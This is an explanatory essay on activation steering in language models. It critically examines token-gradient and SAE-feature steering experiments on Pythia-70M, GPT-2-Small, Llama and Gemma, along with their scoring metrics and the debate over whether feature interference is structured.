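Here e is the embedding of the top token, v is a fixed vector, and ⟨a, v⟩ is the inner product of a and v. A gradient describes how one number changes, but a has hundreds of coordinates, so the formula uses v to reduce a to a single number. If v is the direction of a feature, for example, ⟨a, v⟩ measures how far the activation extends along that feature. The vector ĝ is the direction in which a small change to e raises ⟨a, v⟩ the fastest.

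This takes one forward pass and one backward pass per text. The gradient and feature-direction experiments together took about an hour and a half on Pythia-70M and six hours on GPT-2-Small, using a single processor thread.

### Input-side and output-side gradients as matrices

Let K be the Jacobian of the layers *below* the steered one. It tells us how the activation a changes with the word's embedding e. For a small change ε in the embedding, a changes by about Kε, so ⟨a, v⟩ changes by v · (Kε) = (Kᵀv) · ε. The input-side gradient is therefore

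g = Kᵀv

The output-side gradient of a token with unembedding vector u is Jᵀu, where J is the Jacobian of the layers *above* the steered one. The two formulas have no quantities in common, although they look alike.

They also belong to different spaces, since Jᵀu is a direction in the steered layer's activations, where we want to add it, and Kᵀv is a direction in embedding space. Both have 768 numbers in GPT-2-Small, so we can add Kᵀv to a middle layer, but it can have a different effect there than in embedding space.

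The general rule in Appendix H.1 covers this mismatch. Suppose a direction z_p comes from layer p and we want to add it at layer s. The rule has three cases:

- If s is above p, use z_s = Φz_p, where Φ is a matrix that carries changes from layer p up to layer s.
- If s is below p, use z_s = Φ†z_p, where Φ now runs from s up to p and Φ† is its pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse equals the ordinary inverse when there is one, and otherwise gives the closest substitute in the least-squares sense.
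- If s and p are the same layer, leave the direction as it is.

The steered activation is then A_s + αz_s. An embedding-space gradient starts at the bottom of the model, so only the first case applies when we add it at a later layer. Gong and colleagues build Φ by composing the "linear portions" of the layers in between, but it isn't obvious which portions those are. The residual connection is linear because it passes the state along unchanged. If Φ contains nothing else, it is the identity matrix and the vector doesn't change. If Φ is the full Jacobian K, the carried vector is KKᵀv.

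The toy model with Paris, Berlin and apple shows how much this matters. Its output-side gradients are (1, 1.5) for Paris, (1, 1) for Berlin and (−1, 0) for apple. We now add linear lower layers whose Jacobian K has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), and set v = (1, 0). The input-side gradient is Kᵀv = (1, −2), and carrying it up through the lower layers gives KKᵀv = (5, −2). The table shows how the logits change when we scale each vector to length 1 and add it to the state.

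| Vector added | Formula | Paris | Berlin | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-side gradient of Paris | Jᵀu | +1.80 | +1.39 | −0.55 |
| Input-side gradient, not carried | Kᵀv | −0.89 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Input-side gradient, carried up | KKᵀv | +0.37 | +0.56 | −0.93 |

Suppose we differentiated the embedding of "Paris". If we add its input-side gradient directly, the logit of Paris falls more than any other. If we carry the gradient up first, the logit of Paris rises, but the logit of Berlin rises more. These signs depend on the numbers in K. Adding the output-side gradient raises the logit of its own word for any J, unless the gradient is zero.

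Ignoring the scaling to length 1, adding the input-side gradient directly changes the word's logit by α u · (JKᵀv), while multiplying the gradient by K before adding it changes the logit by α u · (JKKᵀv). Either change can be positive or negative.

Carrying the vector up guarantees that ⟨a, v⟩ won't fall, because its change is α v · (KKᵀv) = α‖Kᵀv‖². If v were the word's output-side gradient, Jᵀu, the word's logit couldn't fall either. So the input-side formula could be linked to the next-word probabilities only through the choice of v.

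The output-side gradient is also easier to compute for many words at once. If the rows of a matrix W_U are the unembedding vectors of all tokens, then the rows of W_U J are the output-side gradients of the whole vocabulary. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) defines J-lens vectors as the rows of this product, with J averaged over many prompts and positions. According to Barez and colleagues, the inner product of one of these vectors with the current state measures how strongly that state promotes the token.

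### Which gradient did they compute?

Gong and colleagues describe the gradient in two ways. Section 3.2 and Appendix I.2 of the ICLR version describe it as the token's gradient *with respect to the layer's neurons*. But the formula in Appendix I.1 differentiates the layer's activation *with respect to the token's embedding*, which is the other way around.

The wording in Section 3.2 can't be taken literally for an input token. The token's embedding doesn't depend on the layers above it, so its derivative with respect to the neurons in those layers is zero. The phrase has two sensible readings.

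The group may have reversed the order and meant the derivatives of all the neurons with respect to the token. Those derivatives form the matrix K, and v is needed to reduce it to one vector. This reading fits both the formula and the overview in the 2025 version, where the neurons are differentiated with respect to the token.

Alternatively, "the token" may mean the model's score for predicting that token. The gradient of that score with respect to the neurons is an output-side gradient for a single text, similar to those the Jacobian lens averages over many texts. This reading would explain why Appendix I.2 describes gradients for all the neurons in the layer that combine into one vector, since that vector would already be in the right space for steering. However, neither part of Appendix I mentions logits, a predicted token or the unembedding.

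The formula is the most precise statement available and favors an input-side gradient, but it can't be reproduced because Gong and colleagues never specify v. The direction of the SAE feature would be a natural choice, but they also used token gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which they had no SAE, so v must have been something else at least there. It could also be a vector of ones, which requires no SAE. The result would then be the gradient of the sum of all the neurons in the layer, which has no particular connection to the feature. In the toy model, changing v from (1, 0) to (1, 1) changes the input-side gradient from (1, −2) to (1, −1).

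The published text therefore doesn't make clear which derivative the group used. Gong and colleagues released their code and evaluation scripts. Anyone who wants to reproduce the vectors exactly would need to check there which quantity the backward pass starts from, which one it differentiates with respect to, and whether the result is carried between layers. The group withheld the list of directions shared by the two small models to make misuse harder.

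### Sentences that lead to the target word

A steering vector is hard to test on arbitrary text because most words are extremely unlikely at most positions. If "London" starts with a probability of one in a million, the vector could make it a thousand times more likely and it would still not be among the model's main predictions. Gong and colleagues therefore wrote test sentences in which the target word was already a reasonable continuation.

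DeepSeek-V3 wrote three unfinished sentences for each token in the vocabulary, with different settings, each meant to grammatically require that token next. For "London", one was "After a long flight, we finally arrived in". For "apple", one was "He carefully balanced the shiny red". This produced about 150,000 sentences for each model.

To test a pair of features, they found the token that activates the target feature most, took that token's three sentences, and steered with the other feature's vector. In the gradient method, that vector came from the other feature's top token. But they sorted the results by an interference value computed from the two features' SAE directions. The gradients of two tokens need not overlap as much as the SAE directions of their features do.

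The sentences make the test sensitive but also easier. "We finally arrived in" already makes cities likely, so a vector only has to shift probability among plausible places. Success here doesn't show that the same vector could make "London" likely in a sentence about cooking.

The target word is also defined by what *activates* the feature. A feature that responds when the model reads "New" might mainly help it predict "York". In that case, even the feature's own direction could do badly on sentences that lead to "New".

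### Two scores for the model's top ten predictions

Both scores use only the ten most probable next tokens. O is the set of these tokens, and p_t is the probability of token t. The target set T contains the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings are most similar to that of the target feature's top token. For a feature whose top token is "Paris", T would probably include some other city names.

The weighted cosine similarity, c, gives each prediction partial credit for being close to the target set:

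c(O, T) = Σ p_t s_t, summed over the tokens in O

where s_t is the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of t and the embedding of any token in T. A token that is itself in T has s_t = 1.

The weighted overlap, w, gives credit only for exact matches:

w(O, T) = Σ p_t, summed over the tokens in both O and T

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four words: Paris, London, Berlin and apple. The target word is Paris, and the target set is Paris and London. Berlin has a similarity of 0.6 to the target set, and apple has a similarity of 0.1. Steering then changes the probabilities as follows.

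| Word | In target set? | Similarity s | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| London | Yes | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| Berlin | No | 0.6 | 30% | 50% |
| apple | No | 0.1 | 40% | 20% |

Before steering,

c = 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.52

w = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30

After steering,

c = 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.62

w = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30

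The weighted cosine similarity has risen by 0.10, or 19%, and the weighted overlap hasn't changed, but the probability of Paris has halved. Neither score measures the target word alone, so a good score means the predictions moved toward words like the target, but not necessarily toward the target itself.

Weighted cosine similarity can also rise without any change in meaning. The probabilities of the top ten tokens usually add up to less than 100%. Suppose they add up to 50% before steering and 80% afterward, while the average similarity of the ten tokens stays at 0.3. Then c rises from 0.15 to 0.24, although the model has only become more certain of the same words. Rescaling the ten probabilities to add up to 100% would remove this effect, but the definition doesn't do this.

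The 2025 version subtracted the score before steering from the score afterward. It also used two rank correlations, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, to compare the order of the tokens that O and T had in common. The ICLR version focuses on c and w, and its charts show relative changes, which can be very large when the starting score is small. For example, raising w from 0.1% to 1% is a relative gain of 900%, but the target set still has only 1% of the probability.

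### Keeping the best strength for each sentence

The group tried many values of α on every sentence. The gradient has length 1 after step 5, so α is the length of the push unless carrying the vector to another layer has changed its length. Appendix I.2 lists 16 values from 0.5 to 20, but Section 2.4 and Appendix H.2 give a range from −20 to 20.

This discrepancy affects what a successful test means. In the toy model, the uncarried input-side gradient lowers Paris, so a negative α raises it. If the tests included negative strengths, a gradient that pointed the wrong way could still count as a success. Such a result would show that the vector affects the target's words, but not that adding it makes them more likely.

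For each sentence, Gong and colleagues recorded the strength that gave the greatest improvement, then averaged these improvements over all sentences and features. This procedure makes even a useless vector look helpful. If 16 strengths produced independent random changes averaging zero, the best of the 16 would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. Results at neighboring strengths are similar, so the actual bias is probably smaller, but it still raises the average.

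The comparison with a random baseline is fairer. For the gradient experiments, the baseline steers with the gradients of randomly chosen tokens. As long as those vectors get the same choice of strengths, they get a similar advantage, so a gap between their results and those of the chosen tokens' vectors is informative. The absolute size of the improvement is less informative, because reaching it in practice would require knowing the best strength for each sentence in advance, and a user would normally set one strength and keep it.

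In the 2025 version, Gong and colleagues also dropped results before averaging if the output ended up closer to the steering feature's words than to the target's. The steering feature has an interference of 1 with itself, so steering with it often brings up its own words. Dropping these results keeps the analysis focused on how one feature affects another, but it removes cases in which the side effect on the target was weaker than the vector's main effect. The averages therefore leave out cases that someone steering toward an unrelated word would also encounter.

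The sample sizes are also uncertain, because the main text of the 2025 version gives 450 target features for GPT-2-Small and 1,200 for Pythia-70M, while its appendix reverses the two numbers. The appendix also reports that each experiment used a sample of steering features from various layers, about 2,000 on Pythia-70M and about 5,000 on GPT-2-Small, because testing every feature would have taken too much computing power.

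## 2025: What token gradient vectors changed in small and larger models

Adding the gradient of an unrelated word moved the predictions of Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small toward the target feature's words. In the ICLR version of their paper, Gong and colleagues found that these effects were roughly ten times as large as those of SAE feature directions, and larger than those of gradients of randomly chosen tokens. But the effect hardly depended on how much the two features overlapped inside the model, which fits poorly with the experiment's underlying idea that the overlap causes the effect.

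### Results on the two small models

The averages cover hundreds of target features in each model, but individual shifts were often small. The table gives four of the paper's examples, with changes in percentage points. It also lists some of the words that entered or left the model's ten most likely next tokens.

| Vector and model | Sentence | Target feature | Entered | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
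| Gradient, GPT-2-Small | "…the upcoming finals will be held in" | Tokyo | Tokyo +0.5, Moscow +0.4, Seoul +0.3 | Toronto −0.7, Seattle −0.5, London −0.1 |
| Gradient, Pythia-70M | "…it is suggested to vote for" | Political commentary | Donald +3.0, more +2.6, @ +1.5 | an −2.0, one −1.5, President −1.3 |
| SAE direction, Pythia-70M | "In the next week, we will go to" | Places | Berlin +2.5, London +1.2, To +1.0 | our −2.9, some −1.2, an −1.0 |
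| SAE direction, GPT-2-Small | "…she felt incredibly" | Sadness | grateful +5.1, blessed +2.8, excited +2.8 | bad −4.7, guilty −4.4, uncomfortable −2.5 |

In the Tokyo example, the gradient came from a feature for terms about prices and transactions. All six listed words are cities, and their gains and losses nearly cancel out (+1.2 and −1.3 points). Judging by these six words, the vector shifted probability among cities but hardly changed the total probability that the next word would be a city.

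In the last row, the sentence begins "After hearing the bad news" and the target feature is sadness, but steering brought in "grateful", "blessed" and "excited". That is a shift away from sadness, although the paper presents it as an example of a shift toward the target. This probably happened because the scores depend on token embeddings. Words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings are often similar, and "grateful" can count as close to "sad".

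To see whether interference matters, Gong and colleagues compared the average effects in the different bands of interference and fitted two regressions:

- Model A predicts the weighted cosine similarity after steering from the interference between the two features. It controls for the score before steering, the similarity of the features' descriptions, and the type of layer.
- Model B predicts the change in the score, with the same controls except the score before steering.

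Without the control for descriptions, an effect of shared meaning could pass for an effect of interference.

Higher interference was associated with larger effects for SAE directions, but the effects of gradients barely varied with interference. The target feature's own gradient worked less well than gradients from the features that interfered with it.

Changing the model that described the features made little difference. When the group replaced GPT-4o-mini's descriptions with DeepSeek-V3's in one attention layer of Pythia-70M, features with high interference and low similarity of meaning still outperformed the random baseline by a wide margin, with both SAE directions and gradients.

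### Can interference be the cause?

The gradient results don't fit either prediction of the idea that a push along one feature promotes another feature's words because their directions overlap. If that were the reason, more overlap should give a larger effect, and the target's own vector should work best.

Gong and colleagues replied in the 2025 version that token gradients are independent of the interference levels defined by the SAE, and that SAE features are somewhat arbitrary. Both points are reasonable, because the gradient of a feature's top token need not point along the feature's direction, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features. But the reply also weakens their case. If the gradients don't carry the interference between SAE features, successful steering with them is not evidence that interference steers the model, and the SAE-direction experiment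 has to support that conclusion on its own.

It is still unclear why the chosen gradients worked better than the random ones. Features with an interference below 0.1 are a better control than random tokens, because the group picked their top tokens and texts in the same way as for strongly interfering features. If the effect hardly depends on interference, gradients from both kinds of features work about equally well. Something about the features' top tokens, or the texts they come from, presumably makes their gradients more effective than those of random tokens. The top tokens may be a different mix. When the group collected tokens from interfering features for the tests on larger models, many were line breaks and similar punctuation-like tokens.

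The weak result for the target's own gradient also fits the input-side formula in the appendix better than the wording in the main text. An output-side gradient would raise the target word's logit at least as much as any other small push of the same length, but an input-side gradient might not. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the group computed the gradients on other texts, used strengths of up to 20, and scored a set of similar words instead of one logit.

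Keeping the best strength for each sentence is unlikely to explain the flat relationship on its own. The group chose the strengths for SAE directions in the same way, and there the effect still rose with interference. But this selection raises every average, which could hide a real dependence on interference. For example, if it adds 1.8 to each average and the true effect is 0.1 at low interference and 0.3 at high interference, the averages come out at about 1.9 and 2.1, so a threefold difference looks like a difference of about 10%. The regressions can't correct for this because the selection is already in the scores they predict.

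The embedding-based scores have a separate problem, especially on GPT-2-Small. GPT-2 uses the same vectors as embeddings and unembeddings, so tokens with similar embeddings get similar logits, and steering that raises one tends to raise the others. The target set is a group of such tokens, so a vector that happens to favor one of them can raise the probability of the whole set, whatever feature the vector came from. This makes large relative gains easier to get, but it doesn't explain why the chosen gradients did better than the random baseline, which has the same advantage.

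### How much better are gradients than SAE directions?

The tenfold advantage over SAE directions depends on which SAE directions are averaged. Steering with many features hardly affects the next token. Gong and colleagues found this when they tried to explain why SAE steering worked much worse on GPT-2-Small than on Pythia-70M. They steered with each target feature's own direction, kept only the features that improved the scores by more than a threshold of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, and repeated the interference experiment with those features.

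This filter made the effects about five times as large on Pythia-70M and about a hundred times as large on GPT-2-Small, which shrank the gap between the two models from about a hundredfold to about tenfold. With weighted overlap as the score, strongly interfering features now gave relative gains of around a hundredfold on both models and on a third, Gemma-2-2B.

A tenfold advantage over unfiltered SAE directions might therefore disappear against filtered ones, at least on GPT-2-Small. The comparison would be fair only if both methods used the same filtered features. Gradients may still be more practical, because someone without an SAE can get a useful vector from a few texts without first finding out which features affect the output.

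### Pushing toward a word is not a test of pushing away

We can learn little from these results about making a word *less* likely. Appendix I.2 lists only positive strengths, and even if the group also tried negative ones, they kept only the result that moved predictions furthest toward the target. If a vector strongly suppressed the target at some strength, the averages would not show it.

The effect of steering in one direction may not predict the effect of steering in the opposite direction. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues multiplied the activation of single neurons by factors from 0 to 20, where factors below 1 suppress the neuron and factors above 1 amplify it. Neurons connected to more features generally changed the predictions more. A few "super-neurons", each connected to more than 500 features, were exceptions. Amplifying them had a very large effect, but masking them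 (a factor of 0) had less effect than masking neurons with fewer connections. Part of this asymmetry comes from the range of factors, because masking a neuron removes its activation once, while a factor of 20 adds nineteen times that amount.

### From small models to Llama and Gemma

The paper's most striking claim concerns transfer. According to their abstract, Gong and colleagues found that interventions based on interference patterns shared by the two small models "transfer reliably" to larger ones. For gradient steering, they tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, models from Meta and Google that have more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. The procedure was:

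1. Choose a type of target word, such as locations.
2. In Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, find the SAE features that location words activate most strongly.
3. Find other features that interfere with these but have different meanings, and collect the tokens that activate them most.
4. Combine the two models' lists. The 2025 version used only tokens on both lists, while the ICLR version used tokens on either.
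5. Give the larger model texts containing these tokens, and compute the gradient vectors inside the larger model.
6. Add a vector to the larger model's activations, and tune its strength.

Only the word lists came from the small models. The vectors came from Llama or Gemma itself, so the experiment tests whether words picked in one model are useful starting points in another. In 2026, researchers took up the separate question of whether one model's vectors work in another.

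A vector can't be copied directly from GPT-2-Small to Llama-3.1-8B because the first model's residual stream has 768 coordinates and the second's has 4,096. Even when two models have the same size, their coordinates need not match. *Features of SAEs are universal* applied an SAE trained on one model to the activations of models trained from other random seeds. On Pythia, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the place in the model. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the mean. Every internal layer from the second block onward scored below 0. The paper attributes this to an unknown rotation, meaning that the models learn similar features but represent them in different directions. Words don't have this problem because "Tokyo" is the same word for every model.

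The abstract also describes the transfer as working "without access to model internals", but gradient vectors require that access. A researcher has to run a backward pass through the model's layers to compute one and edit the model's activations to use it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that gradient-based steering requires access to internal activations. They call the larger models "black-box" because they used no SAEs for them. The abstract's description does fit the paper's separate prompt-based test, in which adding words from interfering features to the prompt made target-type words more likely for some models and word types but not for others.

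It's also unclear how selective the word lists were. When Gong and colleagues built similar lists for Pythia-70M and location words, 10,185 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary, activated some feature whose interference with a location feature was above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the lists together covered more than 70% of the vocabulary. Almost any common word could get onto a list this long, so a listed word working in Llama may be only weak evidence about the particular overlap that put it there.

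### A success rate above 95%, with no baseline

By tuning the steering strength, the group could get noticeably more relevant tokens into the top ten predictions, with a success rate of over 95% for locations, names and emotions. The Llama experiment covered these three types, with about 100 sentences for each. The paper gives no separate success rate for Gemma.

The size of the effect varied widely. On "His body language suggests he secretly", a gradient from a feature for phrases about topics of discussion raised the probability of "love" by 45.7 percentage points. On "Nobody expected the mysterious package to be from", a gradient from a feature for performance statistics raised the probability of "Paul" by 26.1 points. In a sentence about fingerprints, however, no listed name gained more than 0.4 points. Across the fifteen examples in the paper's main table for Llama, the largest gain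 among the listed words had a median of 1.8 points.

The vector also often succeeded just by replacing one place name with another. After "I would like to recommend you to spend holidays in", it raised Switzerland by 16 points and Germany by 8.9, while Italy, Greece and Bulgaria dropped out of the top ten. In a sentence about a train journey, Beijing, Tokyo and Shanghai replaced Venice, Istanbul and "New".

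For emotion words, the targets included both "love" and "hate". On the prompt "After trying the new recipe, my brother absolutely", a gradient from a feature for the word "is" raised "love" by 12.1 points and "hate" by 9.5. Both increases count in the vector's favor, even though they make opposite reactions more likely.

The paper gives a baseline of random gradients for the small models but not for Llama or Gemma. Without one, the success rate is harder to interpret, because the group searched for good vectors. They worked with the first half of Llama's layers, and finding what they call a highly effective vector took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. Suppose a random vector had a 10% chance of bringing a relevant word into the top ten of some sentence. If 30 such vectors had independent chances, at least one would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The real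 chance for a random vector might be much lower, in which case a 95% success rate would be impressive.

### What the vectors did to the rest of the model

Gong and colleagues had chosen the strengths in these results to maximize the vectors' effect, so they expected the vectors to damage the model at those strengths. To find out whether weaker steering was safer, they cut the strength to a quarter for 174 vectors that promoted location words and tested Llama on 500 questions from HellaSwag. In this benchmark, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

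Without steering, the model answered 77.2% of the 500 questions correctly. Steering lowered accuracy by an average of 2.77 percentage points, or about 14 questions, which is a modest but clear side effect for vectors meant to promote place names. Of the 174 vectors, 149 lowered accuracy and 25 raised it. If the vectors were equally likely to help or harm, about 87 would have lowered it.

Some vectors still worked at quarter strength. One, from a feature for numbers that may need sorting, lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. It also changed the predictions for "She always dreamed of owning a small cafe in". The three most likely words were "the" (34%), "a" (27%) and "her" (21%) before steering, and "the" (36%), "a" (28%) and "Paris" (13%) afterward. This is a better demonstration than the larger shifts at full strength, because the same setting had a visible effect and did little damage.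 But the group picked it as an example, and the success rate of over 95% doesn't apply to quarter strength, so we don't know how often a vector brings in the right words without damaging the model.

HellaSwag would also miss many side effects. It scores complete endings, so a vector could make "Paris" more likely in thousands of unrelated sentences and still barely change the model's choice between four endings. Gong and colleagues note that they tested steering only on the next token, and leave longer and more realistic tasks to future work.

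### Do the overlaps have a hidden order?

On their ICLR poster, Gong and colleagues say that superposition in language models is "NOT random". They think overlaps between seemingly unrelated features reflect stable associations that the models have learned but can't easily put into words.

The opposite view is that the overlaps are leftovers from compression. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted connections that superposition creates between features "essentially noise". They trained two very small networks from different random seeds to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. In these networks, the connection between two features is the inner product of their directions, which is Gong and colleagues' measure of interference except for the lengths of the vectors. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interfering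 connections in one did not help predict those in the other. With longer training, the interference became more structured but still didn't agree between the networks.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that random initialization can also assign several features to one neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Gong and colleagues present their results as a challenge to such accounts. If chance were the only cause, models trained separately shouldn't share the same odd pairs. Gong and colleagues found many such pairs in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. But *What Causes Polysemanticity?* offers chance as an additional cause. The shared pairs show that some overlaps have a common cause, but they don't show how many do.

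To test how strange the shared pairs are, Gong and colleagues selected 459,229 of them with an interference above 0.4 and a similarity of meaning below 0.2, and had two language models look for a relation in each. At least one model found a plausible relation for 27.7% of the pairs. GPT-5-mini found many more relations than DeepSeek-V3. Based on their separate totals, both found one for about 8.6% of the pairs, which is most of the 9.5% that DeepSeek-V3 accepted. The models therefore disagreed mainly because GPT-5-mini accepted weaker connections.

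A language model asked to find a link between two random topics will sometimes find one, so the figure of 27.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often this happens for pairs that don't interfere. A second test by Gong and colleagues provides this comparison. They matched each of 3,800 interfering pairs with a pair from the same layer that had nearly the same similarity of meaning but an interference below 0.1. They then gave GPT-5-mini the description and five activating texts for each feature and asked it to choose the more closely related pair.

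It chose the interfering pair 64.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 62.8% to 65.8%. Guessing would give 50%. To get a feel for the size of this effect, suppose GPT-5-mini recognized a real link in some share q of the interfering pairs and guessed for the rest. Then

0.5 + q/2 = 0.643

and q is about 29%. This is a crude calculation, but it agrees with the first test in suggesting that most of the pairs have no link that the model can see.

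The result is good evidence that interference isn't purely random. It also shows that the filter for unrelated pairs let some related ones through. The more of the 64.3% that comes from ordinary relations the descriptions missed, the less surprising it is that steering with one feature promotes the other's words.

The poster also concludes from the pairs with no visible link that models have learned many meaningful structures they can't verbalize. This doesn't follow. If GPT-5-mini finds no relation between "New Guinea" and file compression, the relation may be hidden or may not exist, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Gong and colleagues do treat these links as hypotheses. For example, they suggest that texts about Beethoven's deafness might connect "Beethoven" with expressions of frustration, a pair both models labeled as unrelated.

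### Two ordinary explanations

Some overlaps may come from words with several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning ("bank" for money and "bank" of a river) with pairs that shared a meaning but not a word. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activations overlapped more for the pairs that shared a word. In GPT-2, the effect weakened in later layers but did not disappear.

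They found the same problem in SAEs. Among the features active for words with several meanings, 18–36% responded to both senses alike. Quadrupling the number of features hardly changed this share for GPT-2. One feature in a 32,000-feature SAE for GPT-2 was active for 232 such words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and on nearly half of all inputs. Neuronpedia automatically labels it as a feature for intensifying words about sound or scale.

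Gong and colleagues used automatic labels like this one both to choose unrelated pairs and to judge them. If a label is wrong, two features that respond to the same word can appear to have nothing in common. Besides the two senses of "Card", their examples include a feature for the fragment "acher" that overlaps with one for researchers on the minimum wage, probably because of the surname Wascher. GPT-5-mini could see the activating words in the second test, so shared word forms may account for part of the 64.3%. Ait Hou and Hwa didn't examine Gong and colleagues' pairs, so the size of that part is unknown.

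Other overlaps may come from words that tend to appear in the same texts. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur in passages from Wikipedia. Each word i has a direction w_i, and the network reconstructs its presence as

f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i), summed over all other words j

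Here f is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, b_i is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference from other words, which can help the reconstruction when words occur together but is noise when they are unrelated. Suppose the vector for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7, its inner product with the vector for "December" is 0.3, and the offset is zero. In a passage that contains both words, the reconstruction of "Christmas" is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is correct. The overlap lets the network use a shorter vector, and weight decay favors this because it penalizes large weights. If only "December" is present, the reconstruction of "Christmas" is 0.3 instead of 0, but a negative offset can suppress that error.

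In this network, words that occur together get overlapping directions. Clusters of related words appeared when the compression was strong, weakened when the network had more room, and came back with weight decay. The network is far simpler than a language model, but the mechanism would explain why separately trained models share overlaps if they learn from similar English text, where the same words occur together. It could also explain the overlap between Beethoven and frustration, if Gong and colleagues' guess about his biography is right.

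This also helps to reconcile the two views of interference. The features in Olah and colleagues' main experiment were unrelated by design, so the networks had no pattern in the data to learn. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment, the features had the correlations of real text. Real models probably have both kinds of overlap, and we would expect to find the kind that comes from the data in the shared pairs in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. The overlaps can therefore have an order that comes from correlations in the text, without any deep or hidden structure.

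One test for a deeper order would be to predict overlaps in a third model from those in the two small ones, after accounting for shared word forms and how often the words occur together. If the small models still improved the prediction, those two factors would not fully explain the overlaps.

Even a pattern that recurs reliably may have little effect on what a model writes. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) cites work showing that different models share decodable information that has little causal influence on their predictions. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from translation. In each of two Gemma models, 22 SAE features appeared consistently across four settings. Only one feature in each model had the expected effect of encouraging translation when amplified and discouraging it when removed. The other 21 had effects that were small, inconsistent or in the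 wrong direction.

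## 2025: Choosing vectors by their effect on the output

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions hair doesn't necessarily make the model write about hair. An SAE has separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back. For an activation vector x, it computes

a = g(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc and the nonlinear function g determine how active each feature is. To steer with feature i, researchers add d_i, which is column i of the decoder weights W_dec. For a small push of strength α, the logit of token t changes by

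Δz_t ≈ α (v_t · d_i)

where v_t is the token's output-side gradient. The encoder doesn't appear in this formula. Standard SAE training aims at sparse, accurate reconstruction, so nothing in it forces a feature's direction to line up with the gradients of the words that activate it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the tokens that activate a feature can differ from the tokens it makes the model produce. In Google's Gemma 2, a feature in layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary". When they added its direction strongly, the model continued "She saw a" with "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, did not have "hair" among the tokens that activated it most, but adding its direction produced "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

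The "primary" example may also be relevant to input-side gradients, which describe how a layer responds to a word the model has just read. If adding such a gradient for "Paris" has the same effect as reading "Paris", it should make the words that usually follow "Paris" more likely, rather than "Paris" itself. That would help explain why the target feature's own gradient did relatively badly in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

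### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues score each feature twice, and both scores use a list of 20 tokens from the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to a vector from an earlier layer. The list is only a guess at what a feature promotes, because skipping the layers in between amounts to replacing the gradient v_t with the unembedding vector u_t. In the toy model with Paris, Berlin and apple, the logit lens gives the direction (0, 1) scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, while the real changes per unit of push are 1.5, 1 and 0.

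The input score measures whether the feature responds to the words on its list. Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 texts that strongly activate the feature, found the most active token in each, and calculated the share of these tokens that were on the list. The "primary" feature scored 0.82 and the "hair" feature scored 0.

For the output score, they ran an experiment on the model:

1. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,".
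2. At the feature's layer, find the largest activation of any SAE feature. Add ten times that amount to the activation of the feature being tested.
3. Decode the result and let the model finish its prediction.
4. Among the 20 listed tokens, take the one that now ranks highest, and compute P = (1 − r/V) p, where r is its rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary.
5. Subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model.

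On a neutral prompt, the unsteered value is close to zero, so one run per feature is enough. The rank factor also has little effect, because Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and even a token in 100th place loses only 0.04% of its score. The output score is therefore approximately the probability that steering gives to the most likely token on the list. The score was 0.81 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature.

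Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, output scores were high and input scores were near zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

Those that did often promoted a word that commonly accompanies the top token on their list. A feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses", and one for "have" produced "been". Arad and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than by chance. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce such companion words, whatever their output score. So a high output score doesn't guarantee that the model will write the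 word a user had in mind.

### How much does filtering help?

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the next 20 or so tokens. The average was 0.5–0.6 per text. It rose to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no real difference. A much looser cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4 tokens per text.

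This test is a little circular, because the same 20 tokens determine both the output score and the count. A better test is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which SAE features had done poorly. Its score, from 0 to 2, combines how well a response expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

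| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
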